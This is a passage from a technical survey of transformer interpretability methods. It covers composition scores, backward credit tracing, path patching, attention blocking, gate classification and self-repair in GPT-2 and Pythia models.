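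That average is the chance level, and in a stream of $d$ numbers it is $1/d$ however the strengths are distributed. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, this corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036. Even well-matched heads can have low scores. If two heads used the same 64 directions, all equally strongly, $C^2$ would be 1/64 and $C$ only 0.125. Wang therefore also reports how many standard deviations each pair's $C^2$ lies from chance, with the standard deviation calculated for that pair's own matrices.

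Other comparisons treat the strengths differently. According to Wang, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses only the directions, so a direction that a head barely uses counts as much as its strongest. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also uses data, and measures how much two heads overlap in what they read, or in what they write, on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap. This measure is more useful for studying shared sources and parallel contributions than for studying communication.

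### A map of every possible link

Researchers first applied composition scores to small models with a few heads of interest. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), for example, tracked the key-composition scores of an induction circuit during training. In later stages, the scores fell between the induction heads and first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads.

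Wang scored every permitted pair of components in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The components include heads, individual neurons, the embeddings and the unembedding. GPT-2 small has 633 million permitted pairs, and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion. Because a head passes everything through a few dozen dimensions, Wang could compute the exact scores from small matrices. On one consumer graphics card, this took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

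These are the shares of GPT-2 small's head pairs at least two standard deviations from chance:

| Composition | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

Averaged over the three kinds of composition, between 70% and 89% of head pairs in each model lie this far from chance. Before training, only 2% or 3% do on either side. In Pythia-160m, 61% of the key-composition scores were above chance after 1,000 training steps and none were below. Scores below chance appeared later and made up 27% by the end of training, so training first brings heads' directions together and then moves some of them apart. Wang has no explanation for the many low scores in value composition.

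A score far above chance is weak evidence that two heads have a special link, because the chance level assumes that components could use any direction of the stream equally, and trained components may favor the same directions. Wang therefore selects links with a stricter rule that compares each pair with others of the same kind and the same distance in layers. It keeps 1,051 of GPT-2 small's 28,512 head-to-head scores, or 3.7%. The rule assumes that real links are rare within each group. The number kept also depends on how one estimates the typical spread of scores, since using the ordinary mean and standard deviation would discard 61% of the selected links.

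The selected links connect about 6% of head pairs in neighbouring layers, compared with 12% to 14% of pairs ten or eleven layers apart. A standard algorithm for finding densely connected groups divided the heads into five communities. One of these, with 30 heads, contains all five of the model's strongest induction heads and two of the three name movers from the indirect-object circuit. The previous-token head L4H11 has the highest key-composition score of any earlier head with each of the five induction heads.

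Wang calls this a blind recovery of the induction wiring because the map uses no information about what any head does. But the map alone would have given five unlabelled groups. To identify the wiring as induction, Wang still needed a behavioural test that measured where each head attends in repeated text.

### Removing a community

To test the community of 30, Wang gave GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model's loss was 12.61 nats on the random tokens and 0.21 on the copy, and the difference measures how well the model copies from the text. Wang then took the heads in a group and used an average to replace what each one moves between positions.

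| Heads removed | Copying lost |
|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| L4H11 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 94.7% |

The losses in the first three rows add up to 76.2%, which is less than the loss from removing the whole community. Most of the difference comes from L4H11 and the other 24 heads. Removing either alone does little damage, but removing both does a great deal, probably because each can partly replace the other. The losses from the five induction heads and from the remaining 25 add up to 133.7%, which is more than the loss from removing the whole community, as expected if the two groups carry out successive steps of the same process. The 13.5% is less certain than the other figures because removing one random set of 24 heads caused a loss of 36.1%.

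The test worked less cleanly in some of the other models:

| Model | Heads in community | Copying lost | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
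| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the copy worse than the original block.)

The evidence is strong for GPT-2 small and medium, where a fairly small group of heads does nearly all the copying. There is no such evidence for GPT-Neo, because disabling random heads does almost as much damage. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads, so the same-layer control had to include 222 of them.

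The scores between neurons and heads also have some predictive value. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they can write to the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 reduced copying by less than 1%, but removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. The ranking is therefore useful for finding neurons that support induction, although hundreds of them contribute to that support.

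### Two directions that many heads use

Wang also used the scores to look for directions that matter to the whole model. He added up how strongly all the heads, the embeddings and the unembedding use each direction of the stream, took the ten most used, and kept the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information. He then removed both from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding. For comparison, he did the same with the two directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text (activation PCA).

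| Model | Copying lost, Wang's directions | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Copying lost, activation PCA | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

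Removing two random directions reduced copying by at most 3%. In the GPT-2 models, removing Wang's directions damages copying about as much as removing the comparison pair, but damages everything else much less. In the Pythia models, a rise in loss of 8 nats or more means the right token's typical probability falls by a factor of at least 3,000. A model damaged that badly would lose many abilities, so its failure to copy is weak evidence about what the two directions do. Choosing the directions for Pythia also required running the model, because its weights contain no table of positions. Wang excluded GPT-Neo, where removing random directions already destroyed most of the copying.

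### What fixed weights leave out

Like a token association score, a composition score doesn't show whether the model uses a link on a particular text, or at which token positions. It doesn't show the link's effect either. If a neuron writes in exactly the opposite direction to the one a later neuron reads, the score is 1, the same as for a perfect match, even though the first neuron would lower the second one's input. The score also doesn't measure how active the writing component becomes. Two attention heads with a low score can still communicate if an MLP passes the first head's output on to the second, as in the induction circuit that Gibson, Cui and Reddy studied.

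### Tracing a prediction backwards

Finding out which links a model used on a text requires the vectors that its components wrote there. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, present a method called Unpack that needs only one run of the model. It starts from direct logit attribution and passes each component's contribution back to the components that supplied its input:

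1. Each component at the last position receives credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit.
2. A head divides its credit among the positions it attended to, according to its attention weights and what it copied from each.
3. For each of these positions, one third of the credit goes to the components that shaped the key, one third to those that shaped the query, and one third to those that shaped the value.
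4. An MLP divides its credit among its neurons, and then among the components that wrote what those neurons read.
5. The process repeats with the earlier components until all credit reaches the token embeddings.

The result is a list of paths with signed amounts, in which each step through a head is labelled as key, query or value. On one indirect-object sentence, a path from the embedding of the second "John" in our example, through the first MLP, into the values of the S-inhibition head L8H6 accounted for 14.5% of that head's credit.

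Dividing the credit becomes difficult when contributions cancel. Suppose a head has 2 units to pass back and two components contributed 3 and 1 to its match score. They receive 1.5 and 0.5. If the contributions were 3 and −2, dividing by their sum would give 6 and −4, and these amounts would grow at every further step. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the divisor at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. In this example the divisor becomes 4, so the components receive 1.5 and −1, and some credit is lost. Without this floor, the method ranked "Mary" above the second "John" on only five of ten test sentences. With any tested floor of 0.2 or more, it did so on all ten.

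The equal division between keys, queries and values is also a convention, so a larger amount on a key path than on a value path doesn't show that the key mattered more.

On 100 indirect-object sentences, the best version of the method gave the right name more credit than any other token in 97% of cases. When credit could pass only through keys, the figure was at most 21%. Chen and colleagues then started the process from individual heads to see whether it finds the known links in GPT-2 small:

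| Link | Composition | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% |

The table gives the rank of the best head of the expected type, and "found" means that such a head was among the 100 strongest sources. It considers only the kind of composition that the original study of the circuit reported. With all three kinds pooled, the median ranks were still between 2 and 4. But both rankings leave out MLPs and first-layer heads, which receive a lot of credit because so many paths pass through them. Someone studying an unknown circuit wouldn't know whether leaving them out was justified.

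The method also ranked duplicate-token heads first among the sources of the induction heads' queries, a link that the original study did not describe. Chen and colleagues leave it for later work, so it is only a candidate link for now.

In a further test, the researchers traced the lead of "John" over "Mary" in sentences that repeat "John". The first "John" received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In sentences with three different names, the name in place of the second "John" received 23.9% when they traced its own logit. The circuit therefore cancels most of what the second "John" would otherwise add to its own prediction. In all five Pythia models tested, up to 6.9 billion parameters, the first mention also received more credit than the second.

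To check the underlying scores, Chen and colleagues used the same five models and removed one component's output at a time from the input to all later attention layers or all later MLPs. Removing the output of higher-scoring components did more damage, with an average rank correlation within a layer of 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. This supports using the scores to measure a component's total communication, but it doesn't test individual links or the labelled paths.

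### Why a head attended to a token

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, ask a narrower question: which earlier writes made a head attend to a particular token? Their method, ACC++, also needs one run. It first splits the head's $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions, where $u_k$ reads from the destination, $v_k$ reads from the source, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. If an earlier component wrote $o$ at the destination, its contribution to the match score with position $j$ through pair $k$ is

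$$(o \cdot u_k)\;\sigma_k\;(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each combination of a component and a direction is one candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates when each MLP counts as one component. The method estimates how much each candidate raises the attention weight, accounting for competition between tokens. A signal that raises every token's match score equally has an estimated effect of zero, because it leaves the attention weights unchanged.

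The method then removes the highest-ranked signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. In the indirect-object experiments, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head attended evenly, or 0.16 for a head that can attend to 16 tokens. The method records the removed signals as links and continues the search from the heads that wrote them. A separate search does the same for writes at the source positions. Using two searches distinguishes same-position communication through queries from token-mediated communication through keys.

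Every link in this graph explains where a head attends, so the graph leaves out value composition. ACC++ can find that an MLP wrote an important signal, but not what caused the MLP to write it.

The graphs are small, averaging 85 nodes and 154 links for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals used a single direction. Removing the signals changed the model's performance on the task much more than removing random signals did, although it hardly changed the stream.

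Because each prompt gets its own graph, Franco and colleagues could compare prompts. GPT-2 small's graphs fell into two groups, depending on whether the sentence began with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". In Pythia-160m, the groups depended on the sentence's wording instead. The name mover L9H9 worked in both of GPT-2's groups but received different signals. When the correct name came second, four heads marked it with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and L8H6 wrote a matching signal at "to". When the correct name came first, the signals were more general and related to repeated structure.

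A single composition score cannot show this difference because it averages over all the directions two heads could use. The descriptions are less reliable than the signals. A language model wrote and judged the descriptions, which distinguished a signal's typical contexts from random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

### Input, cost and validation

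| | Wang | Chen and colleagues | Franco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Weights | Weights and one run on a text | Weights and one run on a text |
| Output | A score for every possible link | Signed paths and credit for each token | The writes that directed attention |
| Cost | Seconds to minutes, once per model | One run, then scores between all components and all later sublayers | One run, then a search for each attention weight traced |
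| Main check by intervention | Removing groups of heads, neurons or directions | Removing a component's writes from all later attention or MLP layers | Removing selected signals |

The amount of computation Unpack needs grows with the square of the number of layers, and Chen and colleagues found it considerably slower on a 6.9-billion-parameter model than on GPT-2 small. Studying thousands of texts requires repeating the calculation for each one. The map only has to be computed once, but it gives the same answer for every text.

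All three methods rely heavily on induction or the indirect-object task for validation. These tests show that known links rank highly. They reveal little about how many of the other high-ranking links are real, which matters more when looking for circuits nobody has traced yet.

The link from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads has the best support, since Wang found it from the weights, and Chen and colleagues found it from the model's activity. But neither study blocked only that link, so their results don't measure how much of the copying depends on it.

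## Interventions that separate direct from mediated effects

A composition score shows that one component could affect another, and a backward trace suggests that it did so on a particular text. To measure how much a prediction depends on the link between them, researchers have to change that link in the running model and leave the other links alone. Removing the first component is a cruder test, because it also changes the input to every other component that reads its output.

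### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug affects their health both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), with a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate variable.

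One experiment measured gender bias in a language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The direct effect is the relative change when the word changes but a neuron is held at its value for "nurse". The indirect effect is the relative change when the word stays "nurse" but the neuron is set to its value for "man".

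To study how two components are related, we start the change in A's output instead of the input. Let $a$ be what A writes on a text, $a'$ its replacement, $B(a)$ what B writes when A writes $a$, and $Y$ the logit or logit difference we measure. If B is the only component that reads A, then

$$\text{total} = Y(a, B(a)) - Y(a', B(a'))$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(a, B(a)) - Y(a', B(a))$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y(a, B(a)) - Y(a, B(a'))$$

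In the two-number example, the head is A, the neuron is B and the replacement value is zero. The head's total effect of 1.9 is the sum of a direct effect of 0.2 and an indirect effect of 1.7 through the neuron.

The direct and mediated effects also add up to the total in a full model if we count all later components together and hold the final normalisation fixed. The effects through individual later components need not add up, because one component may depend on another. Vig and colleagues measured effects using a ratio of probabilities and found that the direct and indirect effects still roughly added up to the total, which surprised them because the model is non-linear.

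The direct share of a component's effect depends on its depth. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing an early layer's output has a large total effect but almost no direct effect, while in the last layers only the direct effect matters.

When researchers replace one component's output and let the rest of the model respond, they measure that component's total effect on the model's output. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, call the same quantity an indirect effect because they treat the input as the cause and the component as the mediator.

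### Path patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on another text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two structures that look the same under this test. In one, component A affects the model's output only through component B. In the other, A affects the model's output directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens or partly cancels A's effect.

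Path patching separates them, because it changes only what A sends to B. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace the indirect-object circuit:

1. Run the model on the clean text and on an altered text, in their case a sentence with three unrelated names. Save all heads' outputs from both runs.
2. Start another run on the clean text. Give the sending head its output from the altered run, and freeze all other heads at their clean outputs.
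3. Let the MLPs and normalisation respond. Save what now reaches the receiver, which can be a head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream.
4. Run the clean text once more, with the sender back to normal, and insert the saved value at the receiver. Let everything after the receiver respond.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

In the two-number example, the head is the sender, the neuron is the receiver and the altered output is zero. Step 3 saves a reading of 1, so the neuron writes 1 in step 4, while the head's own write stays in the stream. The logit is 2.2, down from its clean value of 3.9, and this drop of 1.7 equals the indirect effect above.

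If the receiver is the final stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. This effect is "direct" only in that it passes through no other head, since the MLPs are recomputed in step 3. Freezing the MLPs too would give a stricter direct effect that also excludes paths through them.

This is how Wang and colleagues found that L2H2 and L4H11 act through the induction heads' keys at "went". They also looked for heads that act through the induction heads' queries at the second "John" and found no significant effect. This counts against the candidate link from the previous section. Unpack ranked duplicate-token heads first among the sources of these queries, but a component can supply much of a query without the answer depending on it.

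### Testing a whole explanation

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. They rewrite the model so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, the output becomes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies contain the same text, the model produces its normal output. Changing only $x_3$ tests the path through both layers. One can test an explanation by giving the altered text to every path that the explanation treats as unimportant and checking whether the loss changes.

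This was tried on the induction circuit of a two-layer attention-only model. Altering all paths through the model's two induction heads changed the loss on web text by an average of 0.702 per token. An explanation scores 0% if it does no better than this, and 100% if it leaves the loss on every token unchanged.

The simple explanation is that the queries and values read tokens directly from their embeddings, while the keys read what the previous-token head wrote. The refined explanation adds first-layer heads that read the token at their own position and pass it on to the queries and values. For the keys, it includes all first-layer heads, but only what they read from the preceding token.

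| Input of the induction heads | Simple explanation | Refined explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64% | 86% |
| Queries | 49% | 73% |
| Keys | 53% | 56% |
| All three | 28% | 49% |

Much of what the simple explanation misses is therefore same-position communication. The keys hardly improved, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues infer that the keys also depend on tokens further back. Even the refined explanation scores below 50%, although the measure is strict in that a higher loss on one token cannot cancel a lower loss on another.

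### Changing one position or blocking attention

A head runs at every token, so replacing its output at all of them mixes its effects within a position with its effects through other positions. Wang and colleagues therefore patched heads at one position at a time. When they changed what the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John" sent to the S-inhibition heads' values, the logit difference fell. The S-inhibition heads act at "to", so this information must move between tokens.

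Attention blocking is a broader test that doesn't require choosing a writer. To block position $i$ from reading position $j$, researchers set the match score to minus infinity before the softmax:

$$s_{ij} = -\infty \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_{ij} = 0$$

As *Back to the Question* (2026) explains, position $i$ then receives nothing through the value at $j$, and all other connections stay open. Their weights increase, however, because they must still sum to one. In the earlier example, where "Tower" had a weight of 0.74, blocking it would raise each of the other seven weights from 0.04 to 0.14. The head would lose the information at "Tower" and copy almost four times as much from each other position.

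In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used blocking to find when facts reach the last token. On about 1,200 factual prompts that each model completed correctly, they blocked the last position from reading either the subject or the other tokens. Each block covered all heads in nine neighbouring layers of a 48-layer GPT-2, or five of GPT-J's 28.

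Blocking the last position's attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. So the relation seems to reach the last position before the facts about the subject do. Geva and colleagues contrast this method with restoring a hidden state after disturbing the input, which shows where information is located rather than where it moves.

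Blocking a single layer could miss a transfer that can also happen in the next, so *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) tests the model's last two layers together. Wider blocks do more general damage, so they need controls. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how a model chooses between options with names and descriptions, compares each block with blocks on other kinds of connection in the same layers.

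| Intervention | What it changes | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of A | Everything A sends | The output depends on A |
| Path patching from A to B | What A sends to B | The output depends on B's reading of A |
| Path patching at one position | What A sends to B from one token | Where B reads A's write |
| Attention blocking | All heads' reads between two positions, in some layers | Needed information crosses there, whichever component wrote it |

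### The choice of replacement value

Every patch needs a replacement value. Zero is the simplest, but later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages remove information about which name a head outputs but keep the information that it outputs a name. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the objection that both zeros and averages take a model too far from its normal activity. This objection favours using values from another real text.

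The choice of prompts determines which components patching can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This reveals components that handle the person, but not those that make the answer a country, since the answer to both prompts is a country. If both prompts are about the Colosseum, but the correct answer is its city in one and its country in the other, patching reveals the components that select which kind of answer to give.

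Wang and colleagues' tests of the S-inhibition heads show how large the difference can be. They replaced the same heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that differed in the repeated name, in the order of the first two names, or in both:

| Repeated name | Logit difference, same order | Logit difference, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |

Reversing the order of the names makes the model prefer the wrong name, so the S-inhibition heads mainly transmit where the first "John" was. From a test with only a random name, one might conclude just that these heads matter moderately. They also mainly read position information. Changing this information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name at the same position caused less than 8%.

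Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. If a neuron's activity is $a$ on a text and $a'$ on a matched text with the opposite answer, replacing it with $v$ corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 carries no information about the answer, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on a true statement, 1 on the matching false one and 2.5 on average over a dataset. Replacing the 3 with the activity from the false statement gives a dose of −1. Replacing it with the average gives 0.5, which leaves half the signal in place. Setting the activity to zero gives −2, which signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does.

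If later components responded linearly, zero ablation would appear to do six times as much damage as average ablation, although both "remove" the same neuron. In four instruction-tuned models, Ahmad and colleagues found nearly linear responses for most of the later components they tested, but only for doses between −1 and 1. With either type of ablation, the dose can vary from text to text, so effect sizes from studies that used different replacements aren't directly comparable.

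### Removing two components together

Suppose the model's logit difference on a text is 6. We remove A, then B, then both, and record how much is lost each time:

| Structure | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive parallel components | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Chain from A to B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Redundant pair | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Removing one of the additive components loses only that component's contribution, so removing both loses the sum of the two individual losses. In the chain, B uses A's output to add 4, so removing either component loses the full 4. In the redundant pair, either component can supply the 4 alone, so removing one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

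A different structure can produce the same losses. Suppose A and B don't affect each other, but each sends an input of 1 to a later neuron C, which adds $4 \cdot \text{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$ to the logit difference. C adds 4 when it receives both inputs and 0 otherwise, so removing A, B or both again lowers the logit difference by 4.

To tell this case from a chain, we have to cut the route from A to B. To find out whether that route crosses tokens, we have to cut it at one position at a time. Let B be a head at "of" that can read what A wrote either at "of" or at "Tower":

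| Change | Chain within "of" | Chain from "Tower" to "of" | C needs A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A, B or both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cut the route from A to B at all positions | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cut only what B reads of A at "of" | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut only what B reads of A at "Tower" | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The same ambiguity affects the community of copying heads in GPT-2 small from the previous section. Removing the whole community reduced performance by less than the sum of the reductions from removing the induction heads and the other heads separately. This is consistent with two groups that work in sequence, but also with two groups that work in parallel and supply a third component that needs both.

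### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that developed Unpack) classifies how several senders act on one receiver. All of them are required at an AND gate, any one is enough at an OR gate, and their effects add up at an ADDER gate. In the examples above, C is an AND gate, the redundant pair forms an OR gate and the additive components an ADDER gate. A chain is none of these, because its two links have different receivers.

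Which gates a search finds depends on the run it starts from. One can start from the clean run and insert corrupted values (noising), or start from the altered run and restore clean ones (denoising). If both senders lack the relevant information on the altered text, changing only A has these effects:

| Gate | Clean run, corrupt A | Altered run, restore A |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 6 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| OR | 6 → 6 | 2 → 6 |
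| ADDER | 6 → 4 | 1 → 3 |

Noising A misses an OR gate because B is still intact and is enough to produce the output. Denoising A misses an AND gate because B is still corrupted. With an ADDER gate, either intervention changes the output.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an AND gate in which one input comes from another token. A hypothetical head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" only if it receives both words. Corrupting either input breaks the prediction. If both are corrupted, restoring just one doesn't repair it, but restoring the neuron's output does, because that output already contains the results of every earlier step. A component can therefore be sufficient to restore a prediction in a denoising test even though it depends on several others.

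Automated searches for circuits mostly use noising. Chen and colleagues show that three common types handle OR gates differently:

- A greedy search removes links one by one and keeps each removal that does little harm. It drops the first link of an OR gate, finds that the second has now become essential, and keeps that one. The survivor depends on the search order.
- A learned mask trains a switch for each link and penalises the number left on. It also tends to keep one link, depending on the starting values.
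- A linear estimate uses gradients to predict the effect of removing each link while all others stay in place. It finds neither.

A circuit that includes only one link of each OR gate can still reproduce the model's behaviour, and adding the other links would only make it larger. But when researchers remove this circuit from the model, the links it left out keep producing the behaviour, which shows that the circuit was incomplete.

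Chen and colleagues therefore run both kinds of search. They classify links found only by noising as AND links, links found only by denoising as OR links, and links found by both as ADDER links. The two searches should produce circuits with about the same number of links. If one circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER links that the other left out, and these will be misclassified as AND or OR links.

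The classification was tested on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two links into the same receiver. For AND gates, removing two links did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results are reasonable support for the classification, since the joint removals were not used to make it.

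They also compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 links, on the indirect-object task and two others. Removing a circuit found by the combined method reduced task performance more than removing one found by noising alone, as expected if the combined circuit contains more of the OR links. The combined and noising circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, and both did better than the denoising circuits.

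The circuits also varied less between random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 links on the indirect-object task, the average number of links that differed between two circuits fell by about 22 for the greedy search, 5 for the linear estimate and 90 for the learned mask.

In the indirect-object circuit, AND gates usually joined heads with different functions, while OR gates joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name movers acted on the output through an ADDER gate. ADDER gates had the largest overall effect on the output. These results don't establish how common each type is, because the greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three types and the learned mask found mostly ADDER links.

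One of the AND gates joins duplicate-token heads and previous-token heads at an induction head. Unpack also suggested this link, but Wang and colleagues' query test did not confirm it. The studies used different measures of the output, which may explain the disagreement. Path-patching the induction heads' queries, keys and values separately, with both measures, would be a better test than another ranking.

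Chen and colleagues say their contribution is mainly theoretical, because the combined circuits reproduce the model no better than ordinary ones. Their analysis also treats each link as either on or off and assumes the receiver connects directly to the output, whereas real effects are graded and often pass through further gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adopts the same gates and combined search.

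### Classifying a pair of components

The tests below start with the one that takes the least compute. A pair can receive more than one label, and each label applies only to the texts tested.

1. Check from the layers and token positions whether B can read A. If it can't, skip steps 3 and 4.
2. Choose an altered text that changes the information of interest and little else. Patch the path from each component to the logits, with all other components frozen. If both paths matter, A and B make parallel contributions.
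3. Patch the path from A to B in the same way. If B's output and the prediction change, A communicates with B. If B changes only when A is removed altogether, look for a component between them. If B doesn't change even then, any correlation between the two probably comes from a shared source.
4. Repeat step 3 for one position at a time. An effect from an earlier token than B's own means token-mediated communication, and an effect from B's own token means same-position communication.
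5. Remove A, B and both, even if the earlier tests found nothing. A joint loss equal to the sum of the single losses suggests additive contributions. A larger one suggests redundancy or compensation by other components, which the next section covers. A smaller one without a route from A to B suggests that a later component needs both.
6. Start from the altered text and restore A, B and both. If either alone restores the behaviour, they form an OR gate. If only both together do, and step 3 found no link between them, they form an AND gate.
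7. Repeat the decisive test with a second altered text and a different replacement value. Keep the label only if the result holds.

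## Backup components, opposing components and circuits that are not unique

Removing a component often weakens the prediction by less than the component contributed, because the remaining components change their outputs. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important component look unimportant in a removal test. It also makes parallel contributions harder to separate from communication, since a component's output changes after a removal only if its input changes.

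### What a removal costs

Let $m$ be the lead of the right answer's logit over a wrong one, and $D$ the removed components' direct contribution to that lead. The change in the lead is

$$\Delta m = -D + \text{repair}$$

Repair includes every other change. With normalisation held fixed, it equals the indirect effect from the previous section with the sign reversed. In the two-number example, the loss from removing the head was 1.9 instead of 0.2, so the repair was −1.7 and made the loss larger. Self-repair occurs when the indirect effect opposes the direct effect.

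Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split repair into three parts:

$$\Delta m = -D + R + B + N$$

$R$ is released suppression, which occurs when heads that normally lower the answer's logit do so less. $B$ is the net change in what all other remaining heads and MLPs contribute, and $N$ is the effect of the changed normalisation. In one test on indirect-object sentences, the heads removed from Pythia-410M had contributed 0.797 to the lead of the right name:

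$$-0.797 + 0.583 + 0.161 + 0.120 = 0.067$$

The lead grew slightly, so a removal test alone would suggest that these heads work against the right name.

Oskin measured the shortfall on ordinary text in his own model. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a prediction lowered its logit by only 42%, 50% or 47%, respectively, of what they had contributed. Normalisation may cause some of this shortfall. It affects raw logits more than the differences between them, so for other tests he uses the prediction's margin over its strongest competitor. In GPT-2, the ratio of the actual to the predicted drop in the raw logit was negative, which Oskin calls impossible. But the Pythia-410M case shows that removing a component can raise an answer's lead, so a negative ratio alone doesn't prove that the measure is faulty.

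### Backup name movers, the Hydra effect and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues noticed self-repair in 2022 while studying the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. When they removed the name mover heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. The heads that normally lower the correct name's logit also lowered it less. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, where late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading token.

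Also in 2023, McDougall and colleagues explained one of the opposing heads in GPT-2 small. The head attends back to the token the model is about to predict and lowers its logit, a behavior they named copy suppression. If the name movers' output is missing from its input, the head attends about equally to both names instead of singling out the correct one.

Rushing and Nanda made the most systematic early study of self-repair in 2024. According to Ahmad and colleagues, they attributed it partly to normalisation and partly to a few late neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

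### Finding backups after the main heads are gone

A backup that does nothing until another head fails looks like an irrelevant head in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that the two can have the same activity, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone. Their method therefore measures how much a head's effect grows once a chosen set $S$ of main heads is gone:

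$$\text{score}(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(\delta_{u|S})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(\delta_u)\big]$$

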